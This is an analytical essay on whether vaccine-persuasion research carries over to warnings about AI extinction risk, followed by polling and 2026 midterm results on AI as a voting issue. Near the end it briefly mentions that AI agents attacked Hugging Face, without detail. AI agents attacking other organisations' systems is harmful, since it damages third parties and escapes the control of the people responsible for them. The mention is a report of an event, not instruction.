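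Using Trump's endorsement carried little risk by that stage, because nearly all Democrats had already been vaccinated and vaccination can't be reversed. Support for AI regulation is much easier to withdraw. A Republican leader who called for limits on AI might win over Republicans but lose the support of some Democrats. Campaigners could reduce that risk by showing such endorsements mainly to Republican audiences and relying on facts elsewhere.

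### What Czech doctors thought

Doctors' views have a better record of persuading people than politicians' endorsements. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating doctors’ consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors in February 2021. They found that 89% trusted the approved vaccines and 90% had been vaccinated or intended to be. The public underestimated this trust. In a sample of 2,101 adults, the average guess was that 61% of doctors trusted the vaccines, and the most common guess was 50%.

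In March the researchers showed a random half of these adults three charts of what doctors thought, planned to do themselves and would recommend to patients. The other half saw nothing about the survey. They then questioned both groups repeatedly until the end of November. Most people couldn't get a vaccine at first, so the effect appeared gradually. From July, when every adult could get one, vaccination was between 3.5 and 4.4 percentage points higher in the group that had seen the charts, depending on which background differences the researchers adjusted for. The gap lasted through November, and there was a similar gap in intentions to get a booster.

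Few message experiments have found an effect on behaviour eight months later. People reported their own vaccinations, but a second survey company asked the same people again and found almost no contradictions. The size of the effect is less certain, because the margin of error on the lower estimate runs from about 0.4 to 6.6 points. Two weeks after seeing the charts, people's estimates of how many doctors trusted the vaccines were only about five points higher than the control group's, a small change in belief to produce four points of extra vaccination.

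Other studies of such messages have had mixed results. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* reports a positive effect in a small, unrepresentative American sample. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, based on studies run in December 2021, reports that people who perceived more agreement among scientists were more supportive of vaccination, but found no evidence that telling people about the agreement increased their support. Timing may explain some of the difference, because the Czech adults saw the charts before most of them had to decide, whereas people who were still unvaccinated in December had mostly had months to make up their minds.

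AI campaigners can't copy the Czech message directly, because AI researchers are nowhere near 90% agreement on extinction. They would also struggle to copy the chart about doctors' own plans. A doctor who gets the vaccine takes the same risk as the patient, so the chart was evidence of doctors' sincerity as well as their expertise. Many AI researchers who worry about catastrophe still work on AI, so a chart of what they do could weaken the warning.

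The Czech Medical Chamber also helped, since every doctor in the country has to belong to it and it could contact most of them. AI research has no such body. Even with the Chamber's reach, only 24% of the doctors contacted replied, and the result was credible partly because 88% of Czech doctors later did get vaccinated.

### Corrections and frightening stories

*Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues, 2014) provides the best-known evidence of backlash against vaccine messages. The study randomly assigned 1,759 American parents to one of five groups in the summer of 2011. One group read a correction of the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism, one read about the dangers of the three diseases, one saw pictures of sick children, and one read a mother's account of her baby's hospital stay with measles. The control group read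 about feeding birds.

None of the messages made parents more willing to vaccinate a future child. The correction reduced belief that vaccines cause autism, but among the third of parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines, it also lowered the share "very likely" to vaccinate to 45%, compared with 70% in the control group. The researchers suggest that these parents defended their attitudes by thinking of other objections.

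The frightening messages also had unwanted effects, apparently because fear of the disease made parents more afraid of the vaccine. Among parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines, an estimated 13.8% of those who read about the baby with measles thought serious side effects from the vaccine very likely, compared with 7.7% of the control group. Pictures of sick children strengthened the belief that vaccines cause autism.

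The fall from 70% to 45% is large, but it is based on only about 117 parents in each group. Their average attitude toward vaccines was in the middle of the scale and most of them planned to vaccinate, so they weren't committed opponents.

Later studies found mixed evidence that correcting vaccine myths backfires. *Misinformation lingers in memory* (Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala, 2017) tested a list of myths and facts, a set of charts, and pictures of sick children, and reported that these methods often backfired when people were questioned immediately and again a week later. But when Kathryn Haglin (2017) repeated a similar flu vaccine experiment by Nyhan and Reifler, she found no backlash. Nyhan wrote in 2021 that researchers and journalists had exaggerated how general such effects were, and that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

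If parents resist corrections to protect their self-image, reminding them of their strengths or values should make them more receptive. *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents* reports a test of this idea, using the same autism correction in one of its studies. The exercise didn't make parents with negative attitudes toward vaccines more willing to vaccinate, and may have made them less willing.

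The more useful finding for AI campaigners is that a correction can weaken parents' belief that vaccines cause autism and also make them less willing to vaccinate. A researcher who had asked only about autism would have called the correction a success.

### Distrust of drug makers

Vaccine makers profit when people believe them, and the public seems to take that into account. *Encouraging Acceptance of Covid-19 Vaccines*, a 2021 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, gives poll figures on whom people trusted for information about coronavirus vaccines. While 58% trusted health professionals, only 20% trusted drug companies, not much more than the 16% each for Trump and the news media.

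*The impact of vaccine information and other factors on COVID-19 vaccine acceptance* found that people in Thailand who distrusted vaccine producers were more likely to hesitate about vaccination or refuse it. But people who already fear a vaccine have a reason to distrust its maker, so the distrust could be either a cause or a result of their reluctance.

*The Effects of Anti-Vaccine Conspiracy Theories on Vaccination Intentions* reports an experiment that comes closer to testing cause and effect. Participants who read an article claiming that the vaccine industry hid information for profit were less willing to vaccinate than those who read a rebuttal or nothing. But the article also claimed that vaccines do more harm than good, so the experiment can't show how much the claim about profit contributed. To isolate its effect, researchers would need to give everyone the same safety information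 and tell only some of them what the company stood to earn.

Still, most Democrats and most Republicans had taken the vaccine by October 2021, despite the companies' poor reputation as a source of information. Doctors and regulators could vouch for the product, so people didn't have to rely on the makers' claims. Independent scientists might do the same for a warning from an AI company.

Distrust of a drug company makes people doubt its vaccine, but distrust of an AI company can make them doubt both its products and its warnings about AI.

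### Admitting uncertainty and side effects

Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes experiments by Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues with more than 13,000 Danes and Americans. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance reduced both. Petersen argues that hesitation based on real drawbacks is easier to deal with, because officials can still explain why the vaccine is worth taking.

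*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that gave benefits, risks and uncertainties. In the first experiment, 1,959 unvaccinated British adults read either a persuasive or a balanced message about COVID-19 vaccines. On average, the two groups trusted their messages about equally and were equally willing to get vaccinated. But people who doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced message more than the persuasive one.

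Their second experiment is more relevant to AI because it concerned a government policy on a disputed technology. They showed 1,034 British adults either a persuasive or a balanced message about building a nuclear power station. Readers rated the balanced message more trustworthy (4.92 versus 4.70 on a seven-point scale), but those who read the persuasive message supported the power station more. People can evidently trust a message less and still move further toward its conclusion. The experiment had no control group, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the persuasive message had raised support or the balanced one had lowered it.

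Admitting uncertainty might limit the loss of trust when later information contradicts a claim. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, showed 328 British adults a government announcement that was either certain or uncertain about how well vaccines worked. Everyone then read conflicting information. Willingness to get vaccinated fell further among those who had read the certain announcement, by 0.34 standard deviations, and so did trust in the government. They didn't necessarily end up less willing than the other group, since the certain announcement may have raised their willingness more to begin with.

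Some vaccine sceptics blame official communication. In a survey of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that almost 35% said communication by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of that group, or a fifth of the whole sample, felt important information was missing. These are people's own explanations, and some may have come up with them after they had already become more sceptical.

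Candour can also mislead if it exaggerates the doubt. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website to say that studies had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism. CIDRAP's *Words matter* describes an experiment in which 2,989 American adults read the old wording, the new wording or neither. People who read the new wording thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to get recommended ones and trusted the CDC less. The effect was similar whatever their politics. One of the researchers said in the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) that stressing uncertainty where scientists broadly agree creates doubt "out of proportion to the evidence".

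Being open about real drawbacks can reduce agreement at first, but it often increases trust, especially among doubters. There is much less evidence that it protects trust later, because Batteux and colleagues gave participants the bad news themselves instead of waiting months for it to emerge. Ihlen, Fladmoe and Steen-Johnsen (2024) also describe research on admitting uncertainty as mixed.

Experts disagree widely about the risk of extinction from AI, so keeping doubt in proportion means admitting a good deal of it. A campaigner who says everyone will certainly die may persuade more people today than one who says there is a serious chance of it. But some AI forecasts come with dates, and if a date passes without the predicted event, the more confident campaigner probably stands to lose more trust.

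People can stop trusting a messenger and still believe the message. In a 2026 American poll, half of adults were sceptical of the CDC's recommendations, yet most still supported childhood vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *Poll reveals plunging trust in CDC guidance*. People could similarly stay concerned about AI even if they lose trust in those who first raised the concern.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

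A vaccine campaign asks each person to do one thing, usually within a few weeks. Someone who is unsure can ask a doctor they know, and afterward they can see whether they had a bad reaction. AI campaigners ask people to support laws on a technology few understand, and if the laws worked, nobody could point to the catastrophe they had prevented. Most people have never met a university researcher, though researchers may do well in polls on trust. A union representative or a child's teacher might be a more familiar adviser on jobs or chatbots, but neither has a doctor's authority on the science.

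Extinction warnings are closer in form to messages against vaccines than to messages for them. Both tell people that a profitable product could do terrible harm, and that they shouldn't rely on its makers for protection. This resemblance affects which vaccine experiments are relevant, though not whether either message is true. A short passage casting doubt on vaccines made people of all parties warier, while none of Nyhan and colleagues' four messages in favour of the MMR vaccine made parents more willing to use it. If doubt about a product is generally easier to create than to remove, people warning about AI have an easier task than companies trying to reassure the public. However, the passage about autism used a government agency's words and concerned a harm that parents already feared.

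Fear of AI may also be less likely than fear of disease to spread to the remedy. In Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, a story about measles made parents more afraid of the vaccine against it. A warning about AI would have a similar effect if it made people more afraid of the government powers needed to control the technology. Some of Trump's supporters may already react that way, but in the AI experiments that measured support for regulation, frightening articles increased it on average.

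## Whether agreement with the warnings becomes political action

Agreement with the warnings does little for a campaign if the people who agree vote, donate and write to legislators about other issues. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought extinction likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

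If 27% expected extinction and 25% expected it but didn't rank AI as a priority, then about 2% expected extinction and ranked AI, which is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about 4 in 73 ranked AI, or between 5% and 6%. Both shares are approximate because of rounding, but they are so close that expecting extinction seems almost unrelated to making AI a priority. Convincing more people that extinction is likely might therefore add very few voters who care most about AI.

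The claim in Jain's headline that these voters "don't care" is too strong, because a voter who worries about five issues has to leave out three when choosing a top two.

### Why an expected catastrophe ranks low

Some of the 27% may not hold the belief firmly, because people often answer questions about AI loosely. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reports that in a March 2026 survey, 56% of Americans were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job within a year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about losing one for any reason. Everyone in the first group should also be in the second. Presumably the mention of AI prompted some people to express a general unease.

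Imprecise answers can also hide political support. *101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI* describes face-to-face interviews in New York and New Jersey, about half of them on doorsteps. The interviewer asked whether people would be more likely to vote for a politician who supported limits on developing more powerful AI. Some who had just said they hated AI answered "much less likely", apparently because they had heard only the words "more powerful AI". Others gave the same answer because they didn't trust any politician.

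People may also expect the harm to reach others first. In Blue Rose Research's survey, 79% were concerned that AI would leave young people with fewer jobs, 23 points more than were concerned about their own household in the coming year. In Toscano and Stone's January 2026 survey, 47% of voters were not at all worried that AI would take their job within two years. Distance in time seems to matter less, judging by the UC Merced experiment with different arrival dates.

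Others think they can't change the outcome. One man told the New York interviewer, "If 99% of people wanted no more AI it wouldn't make a difference", because rogue actors would build it anyway. A couple of people worried about AI but opposed treaties or politicians that would limit it, because they didn't trust other countries or politicians. Trippenbach and colleagues likewise found that people in their five-country survey saw technological change as something that happens to them. People who feel powerless can accept a warning completely and still see no point in voting on it.

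The best-supported explanation is that other problems feel more urgent to people. Blue Rose Research, which tests messages for how much they help Democrats, found that 61% of Americans thought life had become less affordable over the past year, and only about half could usually buy groceries without worrying much about the cost. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the year.

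AI's low rank in polls of voters' top issues understates the political weight of its familiar harms. A voter who fears losing a job to software may answer "the economy", and one who blames a data centre for a high electricity bill may answer "the cost of living". Blue Rose Research argues that voters see AI and high prices as one threat from a system rigged for the elite. Fear of extinction doesn't fit under any other issue on a pollster's list, so this overlap can't explain why people who expect extinction don't name AI as a top issue.

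Finally, people may rank AI low because they find it useful, though there is little sign that using AI makes them care less about its dangers. In the same research, optimists about AI's future development outnumbered pessimists by 44% to 41%, yet 69% expected AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful. People can evidently like the tools they have while fearing what might replace those tools. The New York interviewer had the impression that the heaviest users were more concerned, and one of the worried groups Trippenbach and colleagues identified uses AI a great deal. To test the explanation properly, pollsters would need to compare how users and non-users of the same age and income rank AI.

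### Searches and doorstep conversations

Trippenbach and colleagues cite several polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, but hardly anyone searched for "AI extinction" over the same period. Their own data on parents show a similar gap. In June 2025, 69% of parents were worried about their children forming a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52% about a friendship. Yet searches for "AI regulation" picked up only that August, with the news of Adam Raine's suicide. But search volume is only a rough guide to political interest, since searching takes even less effort than signing a petition.

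*Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* is an account by a volunteer for Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote an AI regulation bill and ran for Congress in 2026. The volunteer had canvassed for about 160 hours since 2020 and had never seen an issue catch on like this. About 90% of the voters who discussed AI risk with the volunteer stayed for the whole conversation, including the claim that humans could lose control of AI.

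The voters were mostly people who had stopped to look at a flyer, in a district with many graduates, and the volunteer alone judged who had been persuaded. Bores lost the primary in June. Some readers of the volunteer's account doubted that voters had understood the point about control. One argued that most people already feel they have no control over AI, because companies, governments and employers control it, and that they would not think of AI itself taking over outside a film. Another had found that people raised both the threat to jobs and an AI takeover, but took the threat to jobs more seriously. If the first reader is right, some of the people who agree with pollsters about "losing control" are objecting to the control that companies, governments and employers have over AI.

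### What a candidate gains from a position on AI

Toscano and Stone tested how a candidate's position on AI affects support. They asked each of almost 6,200 voters to imagine that the Democratic or Republican candidate in their district had taken one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting the states' power to regulate AI, or speeding up permits for power plants serving data centres. The researchers chose the party and the position at random. They then took the share of voters who became more likely to support the candidate and subtracted the share who became less likely.

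Supporting liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties, especially with their own side's voters. In the 17 states where Trump had done best, Trump voters turned against Republican candidates who wanted to limit states' power to regulate, but Trump voters in Democratic states slightly favoured those candidates. Supporting faster permits for power plants hurt candidates with Democratic voters and made little difference with Republican voters nationally.

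Random assignment makes this better evidence than an ordinary poll, though the comparisons between states are less reliable. Splitting 6,200 people by three groups of states, two groups of voters and six kinds of candidate leaves an average of about 170 per combination, which gives a margin of error of roughly 11 points on the net score. The sample included extra people from Republican states, so the estimates for Democratic states are probably even less precise.

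Toscano and Stone warn readers to treat what people say about changing their vote skeptically. A bigger limitation is that the candidates had no positions on other issues. A voter who prefers a candidate for protecting children from chatbots may set that preference aside after learning the candidate's view of taxes or abortion. None of the three positions concerned extinction.

### What candidates campaigned on in 2026

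The November midterms were the first national election in which AI was a prominent subject. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats ran advertisements about AI or holding technology companies to account. The campaigns spent about $60 million on these advertisements. From 2020 to 2024, Democrats and their allies had run two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech.

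Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and wanted Democrats to keep using the message. It argues that candidates test messages before paying to broadcast them, so more than 130 campaigns must have had evidence that this one worked. Some campaigns may have copied others, though, and $60 million across 136 races averages only about $440,000 per race.

Most of the advertisements were about the cost of living or corruption. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that the Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI and data centres in its suggested messages for almost half of the key races. One frequent message attacked Republicans for backing $80 billion in tax breaks for data centre developers. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that Democrats who took a hard line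 on data centres won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia that Republicans had held for years.

One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. But candidates who attacked an opponent over AI overwhelmingly focused on electricity bills, tax breaks and children, as Trippenbach and colleagues would have advised.

### How the campaign groups fared

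Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections but may not coordinate with candidates, worked on both sides of the dispute over AI regulation. Leading the Future, funded by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules that override the states'. Public First and several newer groups back candidates who favour regulation. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, puts the industry side's spending at $27.9 million and its opponents' at $44.4 million.

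Much of the money went to primaries. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, reports that groups on both sides spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores alone. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

The main candidate Leading the Future backed in the general election was Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Groups opposed to the AI industry did far better. Two of them, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, targeted a total of eleven candidates, all of whom lost.

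A perfect election record is less impressive if a group chose easy races. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC backed 74 favourites, all of whom won, but won only 10 of its 18 competitive races. Groups that oppose candidates can improve their record in the same way by targeting people who are likely to lose. If each of the eleven targets had a 90% chance of losing without the group's opposition, and the races were independent, all eleven would lose about 31% of the time. The true chance was probably higher, because a national swing toward the Democrats would have hurt vulnerable Republicans everywhere at once.

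### Why analysts disagree about the result

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded the next day that AI had not decided people's votes outside some local contests. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took nearly the opposite view. Both could cite polls, which seem to contradict each other only because the pollsters asked their questions differently.

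| Poll in 2026 | What pollsters asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May and June (Jain) | Top two issues | 6% chose AI |
| New York Times and Siena, October (Hashim and colleagues) | Most important issue for their vote, in their own words | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |
| Reuters and Ipsos, October (Hashim and colleagues) | Most important problem facing the country | 3% chose AI |
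| NBC News, October (Reason) | Most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centres |
| NBC News exit poll, November (Gage) | How much AI and data centres mattered to their vote | 56% said they were a crucial or major factor |

A voter can have several major factors but only one most important issue. The exit poll also asked about AI directly, whereas people answering the Times and Siena poll had to bring it up themselves. The two results are compatible if AI mattered somewhat to many voters but was the top issue for hardly any.

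CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives a reason even strong feelings about data centres might not have changed many votes. Most voters who opposed having a data centre in their community backed Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed one, and they still mainly voted for Republican candidates.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it had counted as defeated had records favouring rapid AI development, but it doesn't give the share of such records among the Republicans who won. If that share was also about 87%, a record on AI made no difference. Republicans in Congress generally favoured data centres and Democrats generally didn't, so any election that went badly for Republicans would have removed many supporters of data centres.

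Evidence on the other side has a similar weakness. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests the issue no longer distinguished them from Republicans, who had also turned against data centres. But Democrats in harder races may also have been more willing to try a new message. Nobody assigned the advertisements at random, so the comparison can't show whether they helped.

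Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, take a middle position that fits the polls best. They think AI probably influenced votes through the economy and through anger about corruption and a government serving the rich. A small group of committed voters could also matter in close races. They compare these voters to people who vote on guns and abortion, who have swung elections even though those issues never ranked in most people's top five.

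Local ballots provided the clearest evidence of political action. Voters in 41 places decided on measures concerning data centres, most of them bans, pauses or tighter zoning. The industry lost all but one by Gage's count, or all but two by Reason's. These places don't represent the country, partly because residents' existing anger helped put the measures on the ballot. But the votes suggest that feeling powerless is part of the reason AI ranks low as an issue, because people acted readily when they had a specific decision to make about something nearby. The results don't show how many voters feared extinction, since the measures were about buildings and their electricity use.

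### Incidents, job losses and arguments

Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs of The Argument think priorities will change when people see the danger in their own lives. Their poll offers some support for this, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain compares the change they expect with what happened on abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court ended it.

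The exceptions may have causes other than exposure. Americans were arguing about lost factory jobs long before ChatGPT, and programmers' jobs get a lot of news coverage. The search data after Raine's death are better evidence that an event can prompt people to look into regulation, but the death also led to a lawsuit and an argument about who was to blame.

Blue Rose Research has the best evidence that argument alone can affect politics. It combined experiments on more than 1,000 short videos and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. One script warned of mass unemployment, then promised a new job, health care and protected housing to anyone whose work AI took over. The videos described familiar harms and offered a remedy, and the researchers measured support for a party rather than how much people prioritized AI.

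The timing of national polls can't settle the matter. AI had already risen in Blue Rose Research's ranking by March 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and Jacob Coxon resigned in September, so something else must have caused that rise. The attack, the resignation, Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown and the election campaign then came within about four months. In the October polls, no more than 3% of voters named AI as the top issue, so neither the attack nor the warnings had made it a leading one.

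Job losses would be easier to study because they happen in some places and not others. Suppose 4% of people in two similar groups of counties name AI as a top issue. Employers in the first group then lay off staff and blame AI, and a year later the share is 10% there and 6% in the second group. National warnings and other national news reached both groups, so they would account for about two points of the first group's rise, and the layoffs for the other four. Researchers would need to survey around 1,100 people per group each year to detect a difference of that size reliably, and to assume that the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Even then, the four points could include people whom the warnings persuaded only because a neighbour had lost a job.

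That method wouldn't work for the attack on Hugging Face, because the news reached the whole country at once. But most people in Engagious' August focus groups hadn't heard of it, so researchers could still have told a random half of a large sample about the attack, given the other half an argument about the same danger, and a month later asked everyone to rank the country's problems.
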